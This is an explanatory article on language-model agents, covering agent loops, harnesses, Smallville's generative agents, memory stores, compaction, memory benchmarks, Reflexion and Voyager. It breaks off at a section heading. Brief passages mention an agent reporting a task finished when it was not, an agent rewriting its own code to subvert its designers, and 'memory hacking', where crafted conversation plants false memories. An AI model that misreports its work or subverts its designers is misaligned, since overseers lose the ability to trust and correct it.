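# Generative agents and other architectures built around language models

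## How language-model agents work and where they came from

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions one after another while ordinary software carries them out and returns the results. Some agents perform tasks such as repairing code, searching the literature or operating a web browser, while others imitate people. Researchers and companies have built both kinds since about 2022. The two kinds share most of their components because they have to compensate for the same limitations of the language model.

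The standard example of imitation is Smallville, a simulated town in the style of the video game *The Sims*, which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built for *Generative Agents*. ChatGPT generated all the words and actions of the town's 25 characters. Each character started with a one-paragraph biography, and one of them, Isabella Rodriguez of Hobbs Cafe, also started with the intention of throwing a Valentine's Day party.

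### What a language model does alone

A language model computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. Osmani's *Context Window* gives a rule of thumb of about three quarters of an English word per token. Mathematically, the model is a distribution P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), where each w is a token. To generate a paragraph, software repeatedly runs the model, samples one token, and adds it to the text. Companies charge by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

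Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, counting both input and output, as the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) defines it in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Early GPT models had room for about 4,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, has room for a million, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. That is roughly 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's estimate elsewhere that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

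However large its context window, a language model is "stateless", as Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) put it in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, and its weights (the numbers set by training) do not change. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the application resends the earlier messages with each new one. A model also cannot act by itself. It can write a request to list the files in a folder, but the request is only text, and another program has to read it and run the command.

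A model working towards a goal for days accumulates more text than its context window can hold, because every command result, web page and unfinished draft adds to it. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that no context window on the field's roadmap would hold a 24-hour run. Quality also declines well before the window is full. The usual model design relates every token to every other, making n² pairs for n tokens, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how recall of particular facts gradually declines as the window fills, which engineers call context rot. Anthropic's engineers also wrote, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". A much larger window would postpone some of these problems, but a model with unlimited room would still answer once and stop.

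### The agent loop

The remedy is to put the model inside a loop:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]

repeat:
    context = assemble(history)       # must fit the context window
    output  = model(context)
    append output to history
    if output has no tool call:       # the model has finished
        return output
    result  = carry_out(output.tool_call)
    append result to history
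```

A *tool call* is a piece of structured output that names an action and its details, such as a shell command and the folder to run it in. The surrounding program parses the call, executes it, and adds the result to the text for the next pass. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a short session that begins with a request to fix the failing tests for one file. On the first pass the model outputs a call to run the test suite, and three tests fail. It then outputs calls to read the source file and the test file. Next it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally it reports this in a sentence with no tool call, and the loop ends. The model stays the same throughout the session, and each pass applies it to a longer text.

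This lengthening costs money because each call resends everything before it. As Bolin points out, the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If the first of a hundred calls is 2,000 tokens and each later call is 2,000 tokens longer than the last, the final prompt holds only 200,000 tokens, but the calls add up to 10.1 million, or about $81 of input at the Fable 5.2 price. Providers reduce this cost by keeping the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charging much less to reuse it. At $0.20 per million reused tokens, the same hundred calls cost less than $4, excluding any storage fee. The discount applies only where the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, which is why the Codex team prefers adding a message to the history over editing an earlier one.

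Smallville used a variant of the loop that never reaches a final answer. At each time step, the model produced a sentence for each character, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails", and the game turned it into movement on the map. Whatever the character could perceive nearby then went into its record, where a later step could use it.

### Agents and harnesses

An *agent* is a model and its *harness* working in a loop, where the model chooses actions and sees their results. The harness is all the software around the model: instructions, tools, stored records, the loop itself, and the rules for filling the context window. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula, Agent = Model + Harness. The glossary for Claude Code, a programming product from Anthropic, likewise calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model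 inside it. Some engineers call the harness a *scaffold*. Others use *scaffold* for the instructions and tool descriptions, and *harness* only for the program that executes.

In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) take an older definition of an agent from the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. Under this definition, which doesn't involve language models, an agent is a system that sits in an environment, perceives it, and acts on it in pursuit of goals. A thermostat arguably qualifies. Guo and colleagues use this definition for what an agent must do, and the model-plus-harness formula for how current agents do it. They divide the harness into six jobs: presenting observations, managing the context, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and checking or constraining what happens.

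"Harness" causes more confusion than "agent". *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) traces the word from the tack on a draught horse to the test harness of software engineering, and then to the evaluation harness, which runs a model on a benchmark and grades it. People still use that last sense, so "the harness" in a paper may mean the software that helped the agent or the software that graded it. De Macedo also proposes a stricter definition, under which a system is an agent harness only if it has a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions, such as an automatic check that the tests passed.

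The pseudocode above would fail the control condition. That condition seems too strict for a definition, since a loop with no safeguards still turns a model into something that acts, perhaps dangerously, and a looser definition makes it possible to ask what the safeguards add. The condition still has a good rationale, because without some independent check, nobody can tell whether an agent finished its task or only reported finishing.

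The division of labour between model and harness also changes from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers made the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show this tendency in the same harness, so the resets were no longer useful.

### Soar, game characters and the first language-model agents

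The agent loop is decades older than language models. It descends from the *production system*, a set of rules that each pair a condition with an action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used such rules in *Human Problem Solving* (1972) to describe how people think. One of their examples, which Sumers and colleagues reproduce, is a thermostat. If the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, the thermostat turns the furnace on; if it is between 70 and 72, the thermostat stops; if it is below 32, the thermostat calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater.

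A *cognitive architecture* combines a set of rules with perception, memory and a procedure for choosing among the rules. The two best known are Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, and ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's model of human cognition. Soar has a working memory for current perceptions and goals, and three long-term stores: procedural memory for the rules, semantic memory for facts, and episodic memory for past experience. In each decision cycle, it finds the rules that match its working memory, ranks the actions they propose and executes the best one. If no action is valid, or several tie, it creates a subgoal to work out what to do. Soar can also add new rules to its procedural memory.

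Programmers used Soar to create pilots for air-combat training and opponents for the shooting game *Quake*. Commercial games mostly relied on finite-state machines and behaviour trees, in which an author writes out the situations and responses by hand. *The Sims* and *Mass Effect* used these to give their characters a rudimentary social life. But in all of these systems, as Park and colleagues recount, somebody had to write the available behaviour in advance, and nobody can do that for everything that might happen in an open world. Reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error against a score, removed the need to write behaviour by hand and produced superhuman players of *StarCraft* and *Dota 2*. However, it needs a score, and everyday life in a small town does not have one.

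Sumers and colleagues draw a formal parallel between language models and production systems. A production rewrites one string as another, XYZ → XWZ. A language model turns a prompt X into X followed by a continuation Y, with a probability for every possible Y. On this view, a model resembles a production system with an enormous number of rules that nobody had to write. Nobody can read these rules either, and the same input may trigger a different one next time. The analogy is loose, because a continuation has no stated condition that an engineer could inspect, but it explains why Sumers and colleagues expected the old control structures, with their memories and decision cycles, to suit language models.

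The first language-model agents used very little of that structure. SayCan (2022) was a kitchen robot with 551 ready-made skills, such as finding an apple or going to the table. The language model scored how useful each skill would be, a separately trained function scored whether the robot could carry it out from where it stood, and the robot executed the skill with the highest combined score. It stored no experiences and did no reasoning in text. Later in 2022, ReAct had the model write out its reasoning between actions. By 2023 the older ideas were coming back. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, saved the programs that worked and built new ones from them, and Smallville's characters recorded both events and the conclusions they drew from them.

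### Memory, action, decision and learning

Each of these projects used its own terms for its parts, so Sumers and colleagues wrote their paper to give them a shared vocabulary. Their scheme, CoALA, describes an agent by its memory, its possible actions and its procedure for deciding. They class learning as a type of action, but it is distinct enough to count as a fourth part.

The memory types come from Soar. Working memory is the data the program keeps for the current cycle and uses to build each prompt, so it can hold more than any one prompt. Episodic memory stores experience and semantic memory stores knowledge. Procedural memory covers the agent's code and the model's weights, since both determine what the agent does. In Smallville, an observation that Klaus Mueller is reading a book on gentrification is episodic, and the conclusion that Klaus is dedicated to his research is semantic.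 Park and colleagues' program kept both in a single list, so the distinction describes what a record is for and need not match how the software stores it.

An agent's external actions include moving a robot, talking to a person or calling a website. Its internal actions read or write its own memory. *Retrieval* copies something from long-term into working memory, *reasoning* uses the model to update working memory based on its current contents, and *learning* writes to long-term memory. Learning ranges from logging an event to retraining the weights or rewriting the agent's own code. Sumers and colleagues consider changes to the code by far the riskiest, because they can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

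The decision procedure runs in a cycle. The agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, after which it may receive a new observation. Most agents in 2023 skipped evaluation and selection, because the model proposed a single action and the program carried it out.

Some cases take judgement to classify. Wikipedia, for example, could be part of an agent's semantic memory or part of its environment. Sumers and colleagues decide by who controls it, so the live site, which strangers can edit, is part of the environment, while a private copy that only the agent can change is memory. The vocabulary is still in use, and *MAPLE* (2026), a design for personalised agents, describes the four memory types as a valuable taxonomy. This is evidence that the scheme is useful for describing agents, but Sumers and colleagues surveyed existing systems and did not test whether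 following it makes an agent better.

### Doing a task and resembling a person

"Better" means different things for different agents, and CoALA does not specify which meaning applies. An agent that does tasks is judged first by whether it completes them, for example by whether the tests pass. Guo and colleagues, who survey such agents, add efficiency, safety and the ability to cope with new kinds of task. An agent that simulates a person has no task in that sense. Its makers want it to behave as a person would, including when a person would be late, distracted or wrong. Forgetting an appointment is a fault in a scheduling assistant, but a simulated town would be unrealistic if no one ever forgot one.

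The two aims can conflict within the model itself. Park and colleagues noticed that their characters' conversation could feel too formal for settings such as a husband and wife talking at breakfast. They attributed this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests helpfully.

Resemblance is also harder to check, because someone has to decide what the agent should resemble. Park and colleagues aimed at *believability*, which they compare to the illusion of life in Disney animation, and they say it implies no genuine agency in the characters. A social scientist who wants to predict how a real town would respond to a new policy needs agents that match what actual people do. Someone could find every guest at Isabella's party convincing and still not know how many real neighbours would have come.

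## Memory

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so ChatGPT could not store the invitation to Isabella's party overnight. For guests to attend, other software had to save the invitation and put it back into their prompts the next day. All memory systems for agents save and retrieve information in some way, but they differ in what they save and how they choose what to retrieve.

### The memory stream

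Park and colleagues gave each character a *memory stream*, a list of the character's experiences in plain English. Each record holds a short description, such as "The refrigerator is empty", and the times when the program created and last retrieved the record. At the start, the program fills the list by splitting the character's biography at the semicolons. Later it adds the character's perceptions, plans and reflections (general conclusions that the model draws from earlier records).

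The full list of an agent's experiences did not fit in ChatGPT's context window, and Park and colleagues thought it would distract the model anyway. Summarising the list gave bland results. When they asked an agent named Isabella what she was passionate about, the model used a summary of all her experiences and answered with collaborations and the cleanliness of the cafe. When it was given a few well-chosen records instead, it talked about making people feel welcome and the Valentine's Day party.

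To choose those records, the program scores every record in the list against the current situation. The score has three parts:

- *Recency* is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record.
- *Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the program creates the record. The prompt offers brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date.
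- *Relevance* is the cosine similarity between the record's embedding and the embedding of the current situation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts about similar things get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

These parts have different ranges, so the program rescales each of them across the list and then adds them up with equal weights:

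```
rescaled x = (x - lowest x) / (highest x - lowest x)
score      = rescaled recency + rescaled importance + rescaled relevance
```

The highest-scoring records go into the prompt, as many as fit. Suppose a character has only three memories and somebody asks about the party:

| Memory | Hours since access | 0.995^h | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled parts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
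| Isabella's invitation | 30 | 0.860 | 7 | 0.82 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2.00 |
| Wiping the counter | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |
| A chat about decorations | 5 | 0.975 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.32 | 1.77 |

The invitation narrowly ranks first. Its raw recency has decayed by just 14%, but rescaling reduces its recency score to 0 because it is the oldest record in the list. The size of this penalty depends on the other records. If the character also had a memory from 300 hours ago, of middling importance and relevance, the invitation's recency score would rise from 0 to 0.83.

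The formula has two other odd consequences. Retrieving a record resets its recency, so a record the program finds once becomes easier to find again, while the score of a record it misses keeps falling. The model also rates importance only once, when the record is created, so a passing remark rated 2 stays at 2 even if it later turns out to matter a great deal.

### Forgetting and embellishment in Smallville

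The memory stream let characters recall people and events. An animator called Abigail Chen described her acquaintance Rajiv Patel as enthusiastic about poetry and artwork when she had access to the stream, but denied knowing him when she didn't.

Retrieval sometimes failed. Rajiv had heard that Sam Moore was running in the local election, but said he hadn't been following it too closely. Tom Moreno was unsure whether there was a Valentine's Day party, but he remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, "if one is happening". The program had retrieved his record of the plan but not his record of hearing about the party. The scoring formula doesn't ensure that related records are retrieved together.

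Yuriko Yamamoto's mistake came instead from what ChatGPT had learned in training. She described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations", a book by the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Her memory stream contained nothing of the kind, so a better retrieval formula would not have prevented the mistake. Similarly, Isabella knew about Sam's candidacy but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Outright invention was rarer. Park and colleagues found that the model had made up six of 453 answers about whether one character knew another.

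Over just two game days, Park and colleagues found that retrieving the right records became harder as the stream grew. The problem is much larger for an assistant that works with someone for a year.

### Paging

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) adapts paging, a technique from operating systems. Paging lets a computer run programs that need more memory than it has by moving data between its fast main memory and its disk. MemGPT treats the context window as the main memory and a set of databases as the disk, and the model itself requests the transfers through tool calls.

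The window has three parts: fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. The harness also saves every message to a searchable database. When the prompt reaches about 70% of the window, the harness inserts a warning so the model can copy important facts into its notes or into long-term storage. At 100%, the harness removes the oldest messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and adds their content to a running summary at the head of the queue. The model can still search the database for the removed messages and read the results a page at a time.

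MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions about five earlier chat sessions from 32.1% to 92.5%. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 without MemGPT saw only a lossy summary of those sessions. Each session had about a dozen messages. At the 50 tokens per message that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere, all five would total about 3,000 tokens, which would fit in GPT-4's 8,192-token window. The experiment therefore shows that searching the original messages works better than reading a poor summary of them, but not whether it works better than reading all the messages.

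Paging deletes nothing, but the model has to request a search to retrieve a record, and it may have no sign that the record exists. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory blindness". It also points out that paging out the wrong record produces no error message, only a slightly worse answer.

### Fact stores, graphs and files

Other designs process the history before storing it. According to *Mem++* (2026), Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each new message and compare each one with the most similar stored facts. The model then adds the new fact, updates or deletes an old one, or changes nothing. Mem0 keeps its facts as embeddings in a vector store, which retrieves them by similarity. If a user moves from Leeds to York, the new address may overwrite the old one, and the system can then no longer answer questions about where the user used to live.

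Zep avoids this by building a graph in which people and things are points and dated facts are the links between them. When a new fact contradicts a link, Zep marks the link as invalid, which preserves the history of changes. A-Mem writes a note about each interaction, with keywords and tags, and links related notes. All three still lose whatever the model failed to extract or describe when it processed the message, before anyone knew what later questions would be about.

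The simplest design is a text file. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, which keeps notes in plain files that the agent reads and edits. A person can also correct these files. But the agent has to judge what is worth writing down, and a long file takes up the context it was meant to save. A variant saves the complete history as files and gives the agent ordinary search tools. This loses no information, but each question can take many steps, and the search fails if the agent looks for the wrong words.

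*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) divides memory systems into storage, extraction, retrieval and maintenance. This division helps to identify where a system loses information. Mem0 can lose a fact during extraction or maintenance, while an agent with a complete set of files can only fail at retrieval.

### Compaction

When the history of a single long task outgrows the context window, the usual solution is *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the history with a shorter summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex does this. When the history passes a set length, the harness sends all of it to the model with a fixed request for a summary, and the summary replaces the history in later prompts. Claude Code first tries steps that use less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs.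 According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI is the only agent that checks its own summary, which it does by calling the model again to look for missing critical information.

Suppose a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file. The agent finds the fault, patches it and runs the tests, and the long test output triggers compaction. The agent loses track of which tests still fail if the summary omits the test output, and it may have to work out the same fix again if the summary omits the decision about the patch. The harness usually has the full history on disk, but making a new summary from it at every step would be too expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes 26 minutes.

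No summary can avoid all such losses. *KVMem* (2026) notes that two different histories can have the same summary, even if they differ only in a single number in a tool's output, and a model given only that summary cannot distinguish them. Tirmazi and colleagues prove a more exact result by relating compaction to a standard problem in computer science, in which Alice sees some data and sends one message to Bob, who must then answer a question that Alice did not know in advance. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do the same, however good the model that writes the summary. For example, if the question may be about any one of n coin tosses and the answer must always be right, the summary needs n bits.

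Real summaries fall well short of this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a context containing 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was among them. The resulting answers were about as accurate as random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a decades-old data structure designed for such questions, did much better.

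Repeated compaction makes the problem worse, because each new summary normally includes the previous one, so after several rounds the agent is reading a summary of summaries. Codex warns users that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate. *CliffCompaction* (2026) proposes discarding the previous summary and condensing only the latest stretch of work, so older information survives only if it came up again in that stretch. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a model to compact when it finishes a stage of the work, before its context window fills up.

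Compaction seems to do little harm in ordinary agent work. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six benchmarks, including software repair, command-line tasks and research questions. They compared keeping the full history with compacting it at various limits, some as low as 6,000 tokens. The changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 5.6. Many of these differences are too small to interpret, since repeated runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, have differed by up to 6 points (Liu and Han, 2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*). The looser limits were also a weak test, because the median history with GPT 5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 18,000 tokens, so a typical task never reached a limit of 36,000.

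In a harsher version of the experiment, Belcak and colleagues had the model update a written description of the state of the task after each action, then start again with only that description and the original task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 70.0% with its full history. GPT 5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. One likely reason the scores changed so little is that a programming agent can recover much of what it needs by rereading the files it has changed, which it could not do with a list of 15,000 arbitrary items.

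Belcak and colleagues concede that agents must do worse on some tasks, such as reporting the result of an arbitrary earlier coin toss. They propose logging every message and giving the agent a tool to search the log. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) implements this with a harness that compacts the working history into a summary but keeps a complete plain-text log, which the agent can search by keyword without embeddings or an index. The summary then only has to keep the agent oriented, because the agent can look up exact details in the log.

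### Very long contexts

With context windows of a million tokens, a harness can often skip all of this and send the model everything. No information is lost before the model reads it, but the long prompt causes context rot, a decline in the model's performance as its input grows.

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions about long chat histories, once with the full history in the prompt and once with only the passages that contained the evidence. On LongMemEval, a benchmark whose histories run to about 100,000 tokens, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 58.6% with the full history and 73.4% with the evidence alone. Qwen3.6-27B went from 68.4% to 84.6%, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 84.0% to 92.8%. Even the strongest of the three scored almost 9 points lower with the extra text, although the answer was in the prompt both times.

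Models differ a lot in how well they handle long histories. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) gave two models complete histories from LoCoMo, whose conversations average about 16,000 tokens, and from LongMemEval, whose histories are longer. GPT-5-mini scored 92.9% on LoCoMo and 82.4% on LongMemEval, while GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 81.7% to 48.2%. The two benchmarks have different questions, which may account for part of the drop but can't easily explain why one model lost 10.5 points and the other 33.5.

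Belcak and colleagues also tested giving the agent long documents as files and letting it read only the parts it selects. Across seven benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than when it read everything. Some of the inputs were longer than the model's 200,000-token window, which may account for part of the largest gains. GPT 5.6 Sol, whose window holds about a million tokens, still gained between 1 and 31 points.

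Long prompts are also expensive. Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models and found that serving them with a 256,000-token window costs 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as with a 16,000-token one.

### Memory benchmarks

The benchmarks for memory have grown along with the windows. Most of the figures here come from Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*:

| Benchmark | Material | Tokens of history | Questions |
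|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Chats between two people | about 16,000 | 1,986 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Chats with an assistant | 33,000 to 124,000 | 5,000 |
| MemoryAgentBench | Mixed | 285,000 | 2,071 |
| LongMemEval | Chats with an assistant | 115,000 to 1.5 million | 500 |
| BEAM | Chats with an assistant | 124,000 to 10 million | 2,000 |
| LongMemEval-V2 | Past sessions of web agents | 25 million to 115 million | 451 |

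LongMemEval tests recall of single facts, facts spread over several sessions, the order of events and information that has since changed. It also includes questions that a system should decline to answer. LongMemEval-V2 tests for what an experienced colleague would know about a particular set of websites, such as how a page reacts to a click or which recurring trap to avoid. A memory system takes in up to 500 past sessions and returns at most 200,000 tokens, which a fixed small model uses to answer the questions. Without the history, the best frontier model that Wu and colleagues tried scored 14.1%.

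Many of these tests are easier than their length suggests. He et al. found that a crude search for rare words from the question scored above 50% on some widely used benchmarks, which leaves little room for a more elaborate system to show an advantage. The tests also reward only correct recall, so none of them could show whether a simulated person forgets as a real one would.

### Dedicated memory against plain search

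The most thorough comparison, by He and colleagues, tested 11 memory systems on three benchmarks with three models. The baseline was plain retrieval, which splits the raw history into chunks and fetches those whose embeddings are closest to the question. The memory systems beat the two-round version of this baseline in 9 of the 99 comparisons, by at most 3.9 points, and lost all 33 comparisons on one of the benchmarks, LongMemEval.

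He and colleagues also traced where systems lost evidence. Some lost it while building the store. PlugMem, for instance, kept only about 80% of sampled facts fully intact. But MemoryOS kept 98.4% of them and still trailed plain retrieval on LongMemEval by 7.6 to 10 points. In cases like this, the facts were in the store but were harder to find because the system had split them up, mixed them with unrelated material or reworded them.

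Memory systems that process the history answered some questions that plain retrieval missed, typically ones that required combining scattered facts or inferring a preference. When He and colleagues let the SimpleMem system search the raw history as well as its own store, its LongMemEval score with Qwen3.6-27B rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above plain retrieval's 81.4%. The processed store seems to work better as an addition to the raw history than as a replacement.

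Comparisons with a long context give similar results. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's version of Mem0 scored 49.0% on LongMemEval, where GPT-5-mini with the full history scored 82.4%. A large gap is unsurprising, since Mem0 had compressed about 101,600 tokens to about 2,900. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests stable traits and preferences, the gap was only 7 points. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that StateMem, a newer system built to track changing facts, scored 65.6% on LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 66.6% for the full history and 59.4% for Mem0.

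Memory systems may be popular because they date from a time when models were weaker. Peng (2026) tested this in *MemoryTax* (not the similarly named study by He and colleagues), running each setup once on a single LoCoMo conversation with 152 questions. With GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, Mem0 scored 78% and the full history 74%. With Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 95%, and Pi, a simple programming agent that searched the conversation as one file, scored 99%. Pi could read photo captions that the memory systems never received, and on the 88 questions that did not involve photos, it got only one more right than the full history. Pi cost $6.95, against $17.84 for the full history.

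Older models did not always benefit from memory systems either. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) collects results for GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks. Mem0 averaged 25.1%, Zep 26.6% and MemGPT 28.0%, all below the 41.1% the model scored by reading the history directly. Keyword search scored 48.8%. HippoRAG 2, which retrieves passages through a graph, did best at 53.2%, but it scored lower than plain retrieval in all of He and colleagues' tests with newer models. Search by the agent also needs a capable model. In Peng's test, Codex with GPT-4o-mini scored 28% because it never opened the file for about a quarter of the questions.

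Peng's experiment also shows that extraction limits how well a model can answer from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 45% of the questions from the Zep graph that GPT-4o-mini built, but 87% from one that Opus built itself. A user who upgrades to a better model therefore keeps the gaps that the old one left, unless the system saved the original messages and can rebuild the memory store from them.

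When a history is too long for any context window, designers have to choose a way to search it. On the LongMemEval-V2 benchmark, the best standard retrieval method averaged 48.5%, while Codex, a programming agent that searched the old sessions as files, reached 69.3%. Wu and colleagues then gave the agent instructions, an overview of the files and some helper scripts, which raised the score to 72.5%. Part of the lead may come from the model, because the programming agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and the retrieval systems used the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Codex was also much slower, taking about three minutes per question, while simple retrieval took less than half a second.

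Speed and cost are the best remaining arguments for a dedicated store, but studies disagree about when it becomes cheaper. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculate that Mem0 becomes cheaper than resending a 100,000-token history after about ten questions. Peng estimates between 372 and 596. Much of the difference comes from the setups. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit extracted facts with the very cheap GPT-5-nano and used long histories, whereas Peng used the same model for extraction and answers on a conversation of fewer than 30,000 tokens. A company with many returning users, long histories and simple questions might save money with a fact store. For most other uses, the current evidence favours keeping the raw record and letting a strong model search it.

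### False memories

A complete record can still contain false memories. Park and colleagues warned of "memory hacking", in which somebody uses a carefully worded conversation to convince an agent that an event took place when it did not. The harness treats the false event like any other memory, and it can score well on recency, importance and relevance, the three criteria in Smallville's formula. A model can also add false memories to its own store, if the software saves an embellishment such as Isabella's about Sam's announcement and later retrieves it as a fact. Searching the raw record does not prevent either problem, but a log of who said what allows somebody to trace a false belief back to its source message, which may not be possible if the store keeps only rewritten facts.

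## Reflection and learning without retraining

An agent can have a complete record of events and still learn nothing from it. Because the model's weights stay fixed, the agent must store what it learns as text or code. Smallville's characters stored general conclusions about themselves and their neighbours. Agents that do tasks store lessons from failed attempts, programs that worked and, in some recent systems, new versions of their own harness.

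### Reflection in Smallville

Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a student, which of his acquaintances he would spend an hour with. When the program could retrieve only observations, the model chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour, because Klaus had met him most often, though only in passing. To give a better answer, the model needed to know that Klaus and Maria Lopez were both passionate about research, although in different fields, and neither fact was in any single record.

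The program draws such conclusions through *reflection*:

1. It adds up the importance scores of the events the character has recently perceived. When the sum passes 150, reflection starts. Nineteen events rated 8 would be enough, or 76 rated 2. In practice, characters reflected two or three times a day.
2. The model reads the latest 100 records and poses three general questions that they could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about.
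3. The program uses each question as a search query on the memory stream. The results can include earlier reflections.
4. The model reads the results as a numbered list and writes insights, citing the records behind each one. For example, it concluded that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "because of 1, 2, 8, 15".
5. The program saves each insight in the memory stream, with pointers to the cited records.

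Insights can cite other insights, so they form a tree with observations at the bottom and more abstract conclusions higher up. With access to these conclusions, Klaus chose Maria. Despite her many conversations with Wolfgang, Maria did not know what he might like for his birthday when she had no reflections, but with them she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

No step in the procedure checks whether an insight is true. The citations list the records the model relied on, but the model can still misread them.

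### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to tasks. An agent attempts a task and an evaluator judges the attempt. If the attempt fails, a model reads its history and writes a short lesson, which goes into the prompt for the next try. The agent usually keeps only the last one to three lessons.

In one example, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a text-based household game. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where there was also a lamp, then walked to desk 2 and tried and failed to use a lamp there. It concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. It succeeded on the second attempt. The diagnosis was wrong, since the order of the search made no difference, but the lesson included the lamp's location, which the agent needed.

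With this method, an agent solved 130 of 134 such household tasks within 12 trials. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On HotPotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia articles, it rose from 39% to 51%. The method did not help with WebShop, a simulated online store, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its lessons were unhelpful. A much weaker model scored 26% on HumanEval with or without the method.

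### Voyager, skill files and playbooks

A working program can be more useful than a lesson from a failed one. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 plays *Minecraft* by writing code. The model proposes a task suited to the character's situation and writes a program for it. The harness runs the program and returns any errors and game messages, such as a notice that the character needs two more planks to make sticks, and GPT-4 revises the code. A separate GPT-4 call reads the character's state, including its inventory, and judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the harness saves the program in a *skill library*, indexed by an embedding of its description. For each new task, the harness retrieves the five most relevant programs, and new programs can call old ones.

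Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Without its skill library, it made wooden and stone tools about as quickly, but needed 29 rounds instead of 21 to make iron tools and never made a diamond one. With the library, it made a diamond tool in one run out of three. Wang and colleagues then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. These took 18 to 21 rounds on average with the library and 26 to 36 without. AutoGPT, another agent from 2023, failed all 12 of its attempts at these tasks, but succeeded in four of 12 when it had Voyager's library. Each setting had only three runs, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but AutoGPT's results suggest that the stored skills were useful outside the harness that produced them.

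Today's agents often keep such knowledge in ordinary files. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists skills and their descriptions among the usual components of a harness. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts. The prompt typically includes only a short description of each skill, and the agent opens the full file when it needs it. A *playbook* is a file of accumulated advice that the agent edits as it works, which makes it more like Reflexion's lessons. Voyager saved a program only after running it and checking the result, whereas an agent may add advice to a playbook based only on the model's assessment of it.

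### Whether models can correct themselves

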